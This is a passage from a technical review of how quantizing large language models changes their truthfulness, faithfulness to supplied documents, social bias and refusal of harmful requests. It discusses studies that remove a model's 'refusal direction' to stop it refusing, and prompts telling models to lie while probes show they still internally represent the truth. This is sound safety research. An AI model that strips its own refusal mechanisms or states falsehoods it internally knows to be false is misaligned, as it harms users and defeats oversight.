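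This exception is also the strongest candidate for a truthfulness loss that exceeds capability loss. Ning and colleagues found that an AWQ build of Qwen2.5-14B lost only 2.5 points on school mathematics and 1.3 on TruthfulQA. Both teams used released builds, so they may have tested the same file. But a fault in how the build formatted its answers could also explain the exception, and the GPTQ result shows that 4-bit storage alone doesn't cause it.

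Fu and colleagues say that models of up to 8 billion parameters do poorly on "or" statements at every precision. This is true of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B v0.2, but Mistral-7B v0.3 scored 84.8%, well above the larger Qwen2.5-14B. Half of the statements are true, so guessing would score about 50%. The original Llama-3.1-8B barely beat that, so its stable score after quantization is weak evidence that quantization did no harm. Llama-3-70B started well above chance, and at 2 bits it lost 22.6 points on "or" statements but only 1.8 on affirmative ones.

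The worst 2-bit result is the 44-point drop on negated statements in Llama-3.1-8B. According to the paper's text, the one-codebook build loses up to 40% and using two codebooks mitigates the loss, but the table shows the large drop in the two-codebook build. The table is probably right, because the two-codebook build of Mistral also fell to near chance on negated statements, while every one-codebook build scored at least 89%.

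The better "2-bit" build, which uses one codebook, has a more flexible codebook but also takes up more storage. Each 16-bit index stands for eight weights, so the codebook can hold 65,536 vectors of eight numbers. At 16 bits per number, that takes about 8.4 million bits, or an extra half bit per weight for a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. The other build's two codebooks hold 256 vectors each and add almost no storage.

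The two Llama builds had similar scores on TruthfulQA, 31.9% and 30.6%, but scored 92.0% and 49.4% on negated statements. A tester who relied on TruthfulQA would have missed that the second build could no longer judge a sentence containing "not". This failure is a loss of basic ability, since the task requires only simple facts and an understanding of negation.

### Keeping to a supplied document

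A model can also be untruthful about a text it has been given. Kharinaev and colleagues tested this with HotPotQA, a set of questions based on Wikipedia. They gave each model one passage with the relevant information and two distracting ones, as a search system might, and asked for a brief answer.

The replies were scored with two metrics, AlignScore and answer inclusion. AlignScore uses a trained model to rate how consistent a reply is with the relevant passage. Answer inclusion checks whether the reply contains the correct answer. If the correct answer is "Turin", the reply "She was born in Italy" may be consistent with the passage but fails on inclusion. A reply that names Turin and then adds an invented detail passes on inclusion, but the detail should lower its AlignScore.

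| Build | Llama, AlignScore | Llama, answer included | Mistral, AlignScore | Mistral, answer included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 16 bits | 0.588 | 68.4% | 0.549 | 71.8% |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 0.599 | 67.2% | 0.555 | 70.8% |
| QUIK, 4 bits | 0.550 | 65.5% | 0.537 | 51.9% |
| QuIP#, 4 bits | 0.564 | 66.6% | 0.540 | 69.8% |
| AQLM, 2 bits | 0.547 | 65.3% | 0.560 | 67.9% |
| QuIP#, 2 bits | 0.511 | 61.7% | 0.543 | 68.6% |
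| Refusal removed, 16 bits | 0.444 | 58.7% | – | – |

The 4-bit builds lost at most 2.9 points of answer inclusion, except for QUIK on Mistral, and the 2-bit builds lost 3.1 to 6.7 points. Among the 4-bit builds, AWQ was the most faithful for both models and QUIK was the least. QUIK was also the safest method for Llama on harmful requests, so a good refusal result doesn't guarantee faithful answers.

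Answer inclusion fell by 19.9 points in the QUIK build of Mistral, while its AlignScore hardly changed. Its replies apparently were still consistent with the passage but often left out the answer. This drop fits the broad damage that the build's safety scores suggested.

At 2 bits, Llama's faithfulness fell less than its general ability as measured by SafetyBench. The AQLM build lost 14.1 points on SafetyBench but only 3.1 on answer inclusion, and the QuIP# build lost 19.2 on SafetyBench and 6.7 on answer inclusion. This may be because the passage supplies the facts, so a build can copy a fact even if it can no longer produce it unaided.

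Removing the refusal direction at 16 bits reduced both scores more than any quantization of Llama did. Kharinaev and colleagues suggest a link between safety mechanisms and factual accuracy, but the edit may also have damaged the model in other ways. Results from one edited model aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

### Prompts that tell the model to lie

Fu and colleagues tested whether quantized models stay truthful under pressure by putting an extra instruction before the true-or-false task. They wrote "honest", "neutral" and "deceptive" versions of the instruction and had GPT-4o reword each five times, making 18 prompts. In the original deceptive prompt, they told the model it was a dishonest assistant that always lies.

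Accuracy was fairly stable with honest and neutral prompts, but with deceptive prompts it varied widely between wordings and often fell sharply. This happened at 16, 4 and 2 bits. The paper's abstract describes quantized models as "very susceptible" to misleading prompts, but the original models were too. Fu and colleagues leave to future work the question of how quantization itself changes this susceptibility.

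It is also hard to tell whether a low score under such a prompt shows a loss of truthfulness. Half the statements are true, so a model that guesses scores about 50%, while one that understands the task and always lies scores 0%. If quantization made a model worse at following instructions, it might lie less consistently and appear more truthful. Deception in practice is often less explicit, as when a user says that some people believe a false claim and asks for the model's opinion. Fu and colleagues did not test such prompts.

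### Whether the model still represents the truth

A model that gives a false answer may lack the relevant knowledge, or it may represent the truth internally but state something else. To distinguish these cases, Fu and colleagues examined the activations just before the model answers. At each layer, they trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to tell true statements from false ones. The training data covered five topics, and they tested the classifier on the sixth so that it couldn't succeed by memorizing topic-specific facts.

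The classifier's accuracy rose through the middle layers and levelled off near 100% in both the original Llama-3.1-8B and its AWQ build, under both honest and deceptive prompts. Fu and colleagues conclude that the models still "know" the truth when they lie, meaning that a linear classifier can read it from the activations, not that the models are aware of it.

The probes show only that 4-bit rounding did not erase the information, not that the model uses it to choose an answer. A model that always lies will answer "False" to every true statement, so a classifier trained and tested under the same deceptive prompt could succeed by detecting the planned answer rather than whether the statement is true. Training it under an honest prompt and testing it under a deceptive one would help rule this out.

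Accuracy can also stay near 100% when the underlying signal is weaker, so Fu and colleagues calculated a second measure, the variance between true and false statements divided by the variance within each group. The original models separated true from false most strongly on this measure, so quantization may have weakened the distinction without removing it. Separation was also weaker under deceptive prompts, and weakest for "or" statements.

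*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) found a similar signal in 4-bit versions of three other chat models, using pairs of truthful and false answers. This makes it more likely that the signal generally survives at 4 bits, but without testing the unquantized models, the paper can't show how much of the signal rounding removed. The classifier results from Fu and colleagues cover only the AWQ build, which judged statements almost as well as the original. Running the same test on the two-codebook 2-bit build could show whether that build no longer represents the truth of negated statements or only fails to report it.

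## Fairness, bias and broad trustworthiness audits

A quantized model that refuses harmful requests and answers truthfully may still rely more on stereotypes than the original model, or treat men and women less equally. In an early and unusually broad check, *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong, Duan and colleagues, 2024) tested three models with 13 billion parameters (Llama 2, its chat version and Vicuna) on the DecodingTrust benchmark. The benchmark scores models from 0 to 100 on each of eight dimensions: stereotypes, toxicity, privacy, fairness, ethics, and robustness to adversarial inputs, unfamiliar inputs and misleading worked examples. The study measured general ability with MMLU.

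At 8 bits, AWQ and GPTQ changed every score by less than 3 points, except that GPTQ improved Vicuna's toxicity score by 20.1 points, which is hard to attribute to such fine rounding. The main tests at 4 and 3 bits used Llama-2-13B-Chat, with three quantized versions per setting, each calibrated on a different text sample.

### Gains at 4 bits and failures at 3

The 4-bit builds lost no more than 5 points on any dimension, and their ethics score rose from 54.1 to 76.3 with GPTQ and to 62.8 with AWQ. The ethics test measures whether the model recognises immoral actions, sometimes with a misleading sentence added to excuse them. The 4-bit GPTQ build mistook fewer immoral actions for acceptable ones when that sentence was included. In the other versions, the main change was that it gave usable answers more often. A model that declines to judge scores badly even if it knows the answer, so part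 of the gain may reflect willingness to answer rather than better judgement.

Hong and colleagues suggest that moderate quantization may bring out hidden abilities. But the ethics gain vanished at 3 bits, and the choice of calibration text alone could move the 4-bit GPTQ model's ethics and fairness scores by more than 5 points. Kaya's later experiment suggests a simpler explanation, that a particular pattern of rounding errors happened to push this model towards answering.

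The fairness gain is also less impressive than it looks. The test compares the model's correct and mistaken predictions about whether men and women have high incomes. When the prompt included 16 worked examples, GPTQ quantization shrank the gap between the sexes by over 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. At 8 bits, this happened because the model refused more than half the questions, for men and women alike. The 4-bit model narrowed the gap without refusing more than the original.

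At 3 bits, the AWQ model lost only 3 points on MMLU but about 10 on fairness, and its robustness to misleading examples dropped significantly. The GPTQ model lost about 8 points on MMLU, 30 on unfamiliar inputs and 50 on toxicity. Although its system prompt forbade toxic content, the GPTQ model replied to 80% of the toxicity prompts, compared with 10% to 60% for the higher-precision models. On unfamiliar inputs, it wrote "neg" or nothing where the instructions required "negative".

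Hong and colleagues conclude that tests of ordinary performance can't reveal these risks, but their own follow-up suggests a narrower conclusion. Although MMLU scores didn't show most of the damage to the 3-bit GPTQ build, it also did very badly on a general instruction-following test, which would have revealed the problem.

### Toxic text, stereotypes and unequal treatment

In *Beyond Perplexity*, Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024) measured how compression affects degeneration harm (toxic or biased text), representational harm (bias in tasks where the model picks an answer) and bias between dialects. Compression sometimes reduced degeneration harm while making representational harm worse, and at higher compression it affected some protected groups more than others. Because perplexity is an average, it can miss a change that harms only some groups.

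That evidence applies only partly to quantization, because *Beyond Perplexity* also covers pruning, which deletes weights, and includes just three quantization settings. Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models*, tested seven settings on four models. They also added tests for unequal treatment, in which a model's decisions favour one group. The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The BBQ column is the bias score, multiplied by 100, on questions that don't give enough information to answer. The income gap is the difference, in percentage points, between the shares of men and women the model predicts to have a high income.

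| Build | MMLU | BBQ bias | Income gap | Toxic replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 16 bits | 63.1% | 3.8 | 6.1 | 88.9% |
| AWQ, 8 bits | 62.0% | 5.7 | 0.6 | 88.2% |
| GPTQ, 8 bits | 62.9% | 5.9 | 13.8 | 89.4% |
| SmoothQuant, W8A8 | 65.9% | 5.3 | 5.4 | 87.1% |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 64.8% | 7.0 | 0.4 | 76.6% |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 58.5% | 6.3 | 0.2 | 87.0% |
| SmoothQuant, W4A8 | 47.5% | 2.3 | 6.9 | 24.8% |
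| AWQ, 3 bits | 42.6% | 13.0 | 9.9 | 52.4% |

BBQ bias rose in six of the seven builds and more than tripled in the 3-bit build, though that build also lost 20.5 points on MMLU. The rise depends heavily on the model. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, no setting changed the score by more than 0.8. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model of the same size, the score rose from 2.6 to 4.3 with 3-bit AWQ and to 5.0 with W4A8.

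Rounding may not explain all of Llama's increase. The three 8-bit builds have far smaller rounding errors than the 4-bit GPTQ build, yet they gained almost as much (1.5 to 2.1 points, compared with 2.5). Marcuzzi and colleagues ran each test once and acknowledge that extracting answers from generated text adds variance. They also removed empty replies and refusals before scoring, so the scores for two builds may cover different questions.

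The income gap shows no trend with bit width. With GPTQ, it more than doubled at 8 bits and nearly disappeared at 4, in a test with only 200 prompts. A model that predicts a low income for everyone would have a gap of zero, so a small gap doesn't prove fairness. The 4-bit results for Llama resemble the fairness gain that Hong and colleagues found, but 4-bit AWQ raised the gap from 1.0 to 6.0 in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Little evidence supports the idea that moderate quantization generally makes models fairer.

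Results were more consistent on a test in which the model chooses who should receive something desirable and can reply "prefer not to answer". Stronger quantization made all four models choose that neutral answer less often. The test has only 140 prompts, so the agreement between models is better evidence than the size of any one drop.

The fall in toxicity may not be an improvement. Marcuzzi and colleagues' test asks the model to write toxic text about a group, and the W4A8 and 3-bit AWQ builds also gave fewer useful replies, so they may have become worse at following instructions. That could also explain the opposite result from Hong and colleagues, whose damaged build wrote more toxic content even though the system prompt forbade it.

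Hong and colleagues' warning about 3 bits has therefore held up well, as has their finding, with some exceptions, that 8-bit builds stay close to the original. But the later study did not reproduce their reassuringly small MMLU loss at 3 bits, which was 3 points with AWQ. Llama-3.1-8B lost 20.5 points, enough for any routine check to catch.

### When a lower bias score isn't fairer

BBQ's score falls when a model chooses fewer stereotyped answers, whatever it chooses instead. In the following invented example, each model answers 100 ambiguous questions, where "unknown" is correct, and 100 clear questions, where the text gives the answer.

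| Invented model | "Unknown" | Stereotyped | Against stereotype | Bias score | Clear questions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | 30 | 10 | 0.20 | 80 |
| Abstains more | 88 | 9 | 3 | 0.06 | 50 |
| Guesses | 34 | 33 | 33 | 0.00 | 33 |
| Judges better | 88 | 9 | 3 | 0.06 | 80 |

The original model names a person on 40 of the 100 ambiguous questions, and 30 of those answers fit the stereotype. Its score is its error rate times its lean toward the stereotype, or 0.40 × (2 × 30/40 − 1) = 0.20. The guessing model gets a perfect score. The model that abstains more and the model that judges better have identical scores on the ambiguous questions. Only the clear questions show that the model that abstains more now says "unknown" when it shouldn't.

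In *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention*, Paxton, Wuraola and Thakker (2026) made 50 quantized builds from ten small models in the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and SmolLM2 families and ran BBQ on them with five differently worded prompts. Biased answers became less common in 26 builds, but 20 of those also answered "unknown" more often to questions whose answer was in the text.

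The most extreme case was SmolLM2-1.7B with 8-bit weights and activations. Its biased answers fell by 15.1 percentage points, mainly because it named a person less often. Wrong "unknown" answers rose by 16.0 points and correct ones by 11.3. Accuracy barely changed, from 43.3% to 42.9%, so correct answers that name a person must have fallen by about 11.8 points.

Even the direction of the change often depended on the prompt. The rate of biased answers moved in the same direction under all five wordings in only 14 of the 50 builds. If each direction were a coin toss, about three builds would do so, so the shifts aren't pure noise. But a study with one prompt could easily report the wrong direction for a given build.

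Paxton and colleagues also took questions that a model had answered "unknown" and removed that option. The answers followed nearly the same pattern across social categories before and after 4-bit rounding, with a median difference of about one point. This suggests that 4-bit rounding barely changed these models' underlying preferences, even where it changed how often they abstained.

Quantization can also reduce abstention. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* tested Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3.5-mini on 12,148 BBQ items and found that "unknown" answers fell by 17.4%. At 4 bits, 2.5% to 5.6% of previously unbiased items drew a stereotyped answer, although perplexity rose by less than 3%. At 3 bits, 6% to 21% did. These percentages leave out items that changed from stereotyped to unbiased, so the increase from 4 to 3 bits and the fall in "unknown" answers are better evidence of harm than either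 range alone.

Likelihood tests have a similar flaw. RedditBias and CrowS-Pairs present pairs of sentences and count how often the model gives the stereotyped one a higher probability, with 50% as the ideal. Random damage also pulls that share towards 50%, so a damaged model can appear less biased. With 3-bit AWQ, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B's RedditBias score fell from 72.2% to 61.7%. Marcuzzi and colleagues found that quantization had lowered the probability of both kinds of sentence, which means the models had become less certain rather than less biased.

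In an even clearer case from Al Hakim and colleagues, SmoothQuant broke Gemma-7B-Instruct but moved its English CrowS-Pairs score from 60.9% to 43.6%, closer to the 50% that counts as unbiased.

Multiple-choice tests may also miss bias in open-ended answers. *QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026) found that quantized Qwen and Gemma models kept refusing harmful requests and choosing the unbiased option, but showed bias in open-ended text. Whether that bias appeared to grow with compression depended on which judge scored the text. The result is a good reason to test open-ended answers, but it doesn't establish that quantization caused the bias.

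### Opposite changes inside a stable average

In another invented case, a model gives stereotyped answers to 20% of questions about each of two religions. After quantization, the rate is 28% for one and 12% for the other. With equal numbers of questions about each, the average is still 20%, but the model now gives stereotyped answers about the first religion more than twice as often as about the second.

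*Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) examined 50 quantized models on 13 datasets. Up to 21% of answers switched between biased and unbiased while average bias stayed flat, and uncertain answers switched most often. Within one model, the change in bias ranged from −14% for one group to +18.6% for another. These figures are the extremes of a very large set of comparisons, and small groups produce extreme values by chance, so a typical quantized model will show much smaller changes.

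Marcuzzi and colleagues found that quantization had mostly similar effects across gender, race and religion, except on BBQ, where it significantly raised the bias score for religion in reasoning models and for both gender and religion in non-reasoning models. Paxton and colleagues tested several small models and found that rounding Gemma-3-1B to 4 bits raised the rate of biased answers by 3.0 points on questions combining race and class, and lowered it by 1.2 points on questions about physical appearance. Auditors therefore need results for each group, and enough questions per group to tell a real change from noise.

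### Static and dynamic methods

Al Hakim and colleagues compared static quantization, which fixes its settings in advance, with dynamic quantization, which sets the scale of the activations for each input. They tested instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and also proposed a way to protect critical weights. They conclude that dynamic methods are more stable. But both of their dynamic methods, FP8 and LLM.int8(), use 8 bits, while AWQ and GPTQ use 4, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the method from that of bit width.

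SmoothQuant is static but uses 8 bits, so it helps separate the effect of the number of bits from the effect of using a static method. On Llama and Qwen it was about as stable as the dynamic methods, which suggests that the number of bits matters more for those models. On Gemma it failed completely, while both dynamic methods worked. Al Hakim and colleagues attribute the failure to spikes in the activations, which a scale set for each input might handle better.

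Fairness losses are small among the working builds. No MBBQ score (a multilingual version of BBQ) moved away from zero by more than about 0.013 on a scale from −1 to 1. The largest shift came from Qwen in Turkish with LLM.int8(), which uses neither 4-bit storage nor a static method. On Jigsaw, which tests whether a model detects toxic comments equally well across groups, Gemma with AWQ lost the most, falling from 0.487 to 0.412. A random classifier scores about 0.5 on this measure, so the original Gemma could not do the task either. For Llama and Qwen, no method moved the score by more than 0.008.

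The small MBBQ shifts also disagree with the BBQ results from Marcuzzi and colleagues, although both teams tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 4-bit AWQ. BBQ bias rose from 0.038 to 0.070 after quantization, while English MBBQ bias went from −0.002 to 0.002. The scores already differed before quantization, so the choice of questions and prompts probably accounts for much of the disagreement.

### Languages other than English

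The share of safe replies fell much more clearly for harmful requests in Korean and Arabic. Al Hakim and colleagues used MultiJail, which has the same harmful requests in several languages, and used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to label the replies. The table shows the average change in the share of safe replies across their working builds.

| Language | Originals, safe replies (Gemma, Llama, Qwen) | Mean shift, eight 8-bit builds | Mean shift, six 4-bit builds |
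|---|---|---|---|
| English | 92.9%, 83.3%, 87.1% | −0.1 | −0.9 |
| Korean | 50.9%, 15.2%, 81.3% | −1.1 | −5.7 |
| Arabic | 57.1%, 31.9%, 81.4% | −1.5 | −6.5 |

All six 4-bit builds became less safe in both Korean and Arabic, while in English three improved and three got worse. The largest drop was in Llama's GPTQ build, whose share of safe responses in Arabic fell from 31.9% to 15.3%. A tester who used only English prompts would have underestimated the loss in most of these builds.

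One possible reason is that the original models refused less firmly in these languages, leaving more borderline decisions that rounding can change. This fits Gemma and Llama but not Qwen, which started above 81% in both languages and still lost 6.8 points in Korean and 9.1 in Arabic with GPTQ. Quantizers may also preserve English better if their calibration text is mostly English. A general loss of skill in Korean and Arabic could also lower the scores, because broken replies don't count as safe. Testing the models on harmless questions in the same languages would help show whether this happened.

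### Bit width and the direction of bias

Fairness losses only partly follow the bit-width pattern of refusal losses. Both are usually small at 8 bits and become more common at 3 bits. At 4 bits, the two can differ greatly within a single build. Llama's GPTQ build lost 16.5 points of safe replies in Arabic and 41.8 points on SafetyBench, while its Jigsaw score changed by 0.002 and its English CrowS-Pairs score by one point. Fairness may withstand quantization better than refusal does, but it is at least as likely that these fairness tests can't detect even severe damage.

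Bit width predicts lost accuracy better than it predicts whether bias will rise or fall. Paxton and colleagues found that 4-bit rounding lowered BBQ accuracy in all ten models, but biased answers increased by 3.2 points in Qwen3-1.7B and decreased by 1.8 in Qwen3-8B. The changes in bias differed even more between two of Marcuzzi and colleagues' Llama builds. The W4A8 build lost 15.6 points on MMLU and its BBQ bias fell, while the 3-bit AWQ build lost 20.5 points and its bias more than tripled.

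## Measurements and repairs inside the model

Bit width, perplexity and general quality scores do not reliably predict which quantized builds will refuse less. Measurements of a model's internal activations do not reliably identify the builds whose behaviour changes either, though several move in the expected direction. Such measurements might still prove better predictors, because they could show whether rounding has damaged the signals that lead to a refusal. They would also take less compute, since a tester can make them before the model writes a reply. If a repair that uses a different way of rounding restores a model's refusals at the same bit width, the bit width alone did not make the loss unavoidable.

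### How to compute a refusal direction

As a model reads a prompt, each layer produces an activation vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, for every token. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Andy Arditi and colleagues recorded these vectors at the end of many harmful and many harmless requests. They averaged each set and subtracted:

*r* = (average activation on harmful requests) − (average activation on harmless requests)

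They calculated *r* at several layers and token positions and kept the version that controlled refusal best. Removing this direction from the activations largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. These results are evidence that the direction mediates refusal rather than just accompanying it.

A prompt's position along the refusal direction *r* is its projection, *h* · *r* / ‖*r*‖, where *h* is the prompt's activation. Suppose activations had only two numbers and averaged (6, 3) on harmful requests and (2, 3) on harmless ones. The refusal direction would be the difference, (4, 0), and a prompt with the activation (4.5, 1) would have a projection of 4.5.

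Researchers compare the direction *r* in the original build with the direction *r*′ in the quantized build using cosine similarity, *r* · *r*′ / (‖*r*‖ ‖*r*′‖), which is 1 if the two vectors point the same way. A cosine of 0.99 means an angle of about 8 degrees, and 0.97 about 14. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions have a cosine close to 0, so both values indicate that the direction has barely turned. Cosine similarity does not depend on the vectors' lengths, however, so (4, 0) and (1, 0) have a cosine of 1 even though the gap between harmful and harmless requests is four times as large in the first.

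### The direction survives quantization

Kaya, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) found cosines above 0.99 between the refusal directions before and after 8-bit and AWQ quantization. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, the cosine stayed above 0.97 in all 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds, including the GPTQ build of Llama-3.2-1B, whose refusal rate fell 44 points according to the judge. The direction that controls refusal seems to survive quantization even when the model refuses much less often.

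The mismatched software in that audit may explain some of this puzzle, because Kadadekar compared refusal rates across two programs but internal directions within one. If missing chat markers caused much of the refusal loss, we would expect this result, because the different prompt format could change the replies even if rounding left the direction intact.

The statistical tests are also weak. Kadadekar found almost no correlation (−0.144) between the cosine and the index based on the wording of refusals. The paper gives the sample size as 17, but the reported p-value of 0.673 fits a sample of 11, the number of quantized builds. With 11 builds, only a correlation stronger than about 0.6 would be statistically significant.

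In another test, the cosine did not separate the hidden-danger builds from the others (p = 0.606). But the four AWQ and GPTQ builds among the others also refused much less, so even a perfect measure of damage to refusal might not separate the two groups.

### How refusals can change along an unchanged direction

The refusal direction is the difference between two average activations, so it can stay the same even when every prompt's activation shifts. In the invented example below, a model refuses any request whose projection onto this direction is above 4.

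| | Original | Every prompt moves down by 1 | Distances from the harmless average halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless average | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Harmful average | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Borderline harmful request | 4.5 | 3.5 | 3.25 |
| Model refuses the borderline request | yes | no | no |
| Cosine with the original direction | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the middle column, rounding adds the same error to every activation, and the subtraction cancels it. In the last column, the signal is weaker, but cosine similarity does not depend on a vector's length. Errors that raise the signal for some prompts and lower it for others can also cancel in the averages while changing individual decisions. Rounding also affects the later layers that turn the signal into words, so it could raise or lower the cutoff without changing anything at the layer where the tester measures the direction.

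A high cosine similarity shows that the model still separates harmful from harmless requests along the same axis. To predict refusals, a tester also needs to know where each prompt lies on that axis relative to the cutoff.

### Moving along the direction

Kaya measured these positions for each prompt in the behavioural tests by projecting the build's activation just before the reply onto the original model's refusal direction. Kaya then compared this projection with the original model's. Lower values should go with more compliance. In the table, "shift" is the change in compliance in percentage points.

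| Model and test | Build | Change in projection | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, opening supplied | Default 4-bit | −0.80 | +6.2 |
| | Mirrored error | +0.13 | −3.0 |
| | Half error | −0.36 | +2.7 |
| | Double error | −2.16 | +10.7 |
| | MXFP4 | −0.61 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, jailbreak prompts | Default 4-bit | −1.42 | −2.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreak prompts | Default 4-bit | +0.13 | −10.3 |
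| | Mirrored error | −0.13 | +3.7 |
| | Double error | −0.33 | −17.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, opening supplied | Default 4-bit | +0.11 | 0.0 |

The default builds and their mirrors all moved as predicted. In Qwen2.5-3B, the projection also fell further as the error grew. On these builds alone, the refusal direction would seem to explain both shifts well.

The other builds weaken that explanation. MXFP4 and one of the copies with Gaussian error each lowered Qwen2.5-3B's projection about three quarters as much as the default build did, but neither made the model more compliant. The default build's projection fell most on the jailbreak prompts, where its behaviour did not change significantly. In Llama-3.2-3B, doubling the error reduced compliance the most but moved the projection in the direction opposite to the one the explanation predicts.

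Qwen2.5-3B's change in projection splits, like the behavioural shifts, into a part that reverses when the error is reversed (−0.47) and a part that stays the same (−0.34). Errors of this size may therefore tend to lower this model's projection whatever their pattern, without a matching change in behaviour. A screen based on the projection would then flag many harmless builds.

Across all the builds Kaya measured, the rank correlation between projection and compliance was −0.44 for Qwen2.5-3B (15 builds, p = 0.10) and −0.54 for Llama-3.2-3B (14 builds, p = 0.047). Both correlations have the expected sign, but several builds are scaled or mirrored versions of one error, so the data points are not all independent. The projection may capture only part of what changes, because Kaya measured it at one layer and refusal also depends on how later layers use it. One could test whether the projection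 causes the shift in compliance by restoring a build's projections to the original model's values and checking whether its refusals return.

### Entropy, calibration and safety neurons

Kadadekar tried three other internal measurements on the AWQ and GPTQ builds. One was the change in the entropy of the first token. Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible openings, which might make its refusals less consistent. The change in entropy did not separate hidden-danger builds from neutral ones (p = 0.606), and its correlation with the refusal-wording index was only 0.083. Changes in the models' confidence did no better, with every correlation weaker than 0.09.

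In the remaining test, Kadadekar measured quantization error in individual neurons. A neuron counted as safety-associated if it was in the top 5% of its layer for the difference in activation between harmful and harmless prompts in the original model. These neurons had 1.39 times as much quantization error as the others, a statistically significant difference (p = 4.89 × 10⁻⁷). But the difference appeared across the quantized builds in general and did not distinguish the dangerous ones from the rest.

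It is also unclear whether rounding harms these neurons because they handle safety. Neurons whose activations differ greatly between two sets of prompts are likely to have large activations in general, and larger values tend to have larger absolute rounding errors. Comparing these neurons with others whose activations are similarly large would show whether size alone explains the error. If these neurons still had larger errors, restoring only them to 16 bits would show whether the extra error affects refusal.

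### Words the model is ready to use

A model can also recognise danger without refusing. *Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure recognition separately from behaviour. It uses the Jacobian lens, a recent tool that converts the activation at a given layer into a ranked list of words the model is ready to use later. Just before each reply, it takes the top 100 tokens at every layer and counts those on a fixed list of 170 words about refusal, risk and illegality.

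They compared 313 harmful prompts from the StrongREJECT benchmark with 320 harmless prompts that contain alarming words. Their main score, SafetyAUC, is the probability that a random harmful prompt has a higher count than a random harmless one, so 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation. They then generated replies to the harmful prompts and scored those replies with StrongREJECT's grader. The 4-bit builds use NF4.

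| Model | SafetyAUC, original | SafetyAUC, 4 bits | Harmful replies, original | Harmful replies, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.975 | 0.975 | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.979 | 0.973 | 6.7% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.973 | 0.969 | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.895 | 0.854 | 20.4% | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, extra safety training | 0.976 | 0.979 | 34.5% | 32.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, refusal removed | 0.593 | 0.679 | 90.4% | 87.5% |

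At 8 bits, no score changed by more than 0.011. At 4 bits, the separation was almost unchanged in four of the six models. It clearly weakened in Qwen3-1.7B, but that model gave five fewer harmful replies on this test than before quantization.

Prosvirnin and colleagues also counted words that suggest willingness to comply, such as those that introduce instructions. They combined both counts into a score called Safety Headroom, which falls when safety words separate the prompts less well or when compliance words shift towards harmful prompts. The score fell by 0.044 to 0.088 in all three ordinary Qwen3 models at 4 bits. The researchers conclude that rising compliance on dangerous prompts is the main vulnerability of quantized models, but the models' replies don't support this, because the share of harmful replies fell or stayed the same in all three. Stronger attacks might exploit the reduced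 headroom, but no one has tested this.

The word lists also limit what the score can show. Removing the refusal direction makes refusal words less likely, which lowers SafetyAUC even if the model still represents the request as harmful. Prosvirnin and colleagues cite Zhao and colleagues (2025), who found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. Compliance words are harder still to interpret, because a polite refusal often includes an offer to help with something else. The model with extra safety training has a different problem. Its replies open with a warning that the request is illegal and then suggest an alternative, and the grader often marked such replies as harmful.

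### Decisions with a small margin

Decision margins give a better account of which prompts change. If rounding changes each weight *w* by a small error *e*, a decision's margin *m* (its lead over the next best option) becomes approximately

*m*′ ≈ *m* + Σ (∂*m*/∂*w*) *e*

The sum is the total change in the margin from all the errors. The decision flips if the sum is less than −*m*. If the sums were normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1, 31% of decisions with a margin of 0.5 would flip, compared with 2.3% of those with a margin of 2.

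Razan and Shivam found that rounding broke the weakest refusals, which fits this account. According to Kaya, they also compared random noise in the weights with real 4-bit rounding, and the noise predicted fewer flips in the first token of a reply than real rounding caused. The amount of error is therefore not enough to predict the number of flips. Real rounding errors may line up more closely with the weights that affect the margin, or they may push many margins in the same direction.

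Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama studied 16 models in *Which Decisions Low-Bit Quantization Breaks, and How to Predict Them* (August 2026). According to Kaya's summary, they found that quantization shrinks margins rather than just adding random noise, and affects some kinds of decision more than others. This seems to conflict with Felicio's finding that compression reduced the margins of close decisions only about half the time.

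Both could be right if rounding shrinks every margin by a similar proportion and also adds noise. A 10% reduction lowers a margin of 5 by 0.5, which is much easier to see than the 0.01 it takes from a margin of 0.1, where noise determines whether the margin grows or shrinks. Shrinkage alone can't flip a greedy decision, because 90% of a positive margin is still positive, but it could matter when users sample at higher temperatures.

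A small margin identifies a fragile decision, but that decision may be to comply or to refuse. Suppose a test set has 100 weak refusals and 40 weak decisions to comply, and rounding flips 30% of each. Thirty prompts change to compliance and 12 change to refusal, so compliance rises by 18 prompts even though both kinds of decision flip at the same rate. Almost any error would shift a model with this imbalance in the same direction. In Kaya's two models, the effects of random errors averaged close to zero, so the imbalance can't explain most of their shifts. Margins can help an auditor choose which prompts to test, but the auditor still has to run the quantized build to find out which way the decisions change.

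### Repairing a build without more bits

Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, changed what the quantizer tries to preserve. Their builds use 4-bit weights and 4-bit activations (W4A4). Before rounding, they insert a matrix *T* and its inverse into each layer:

*WX* = (*WT*)(*T*⁻¹*X*)

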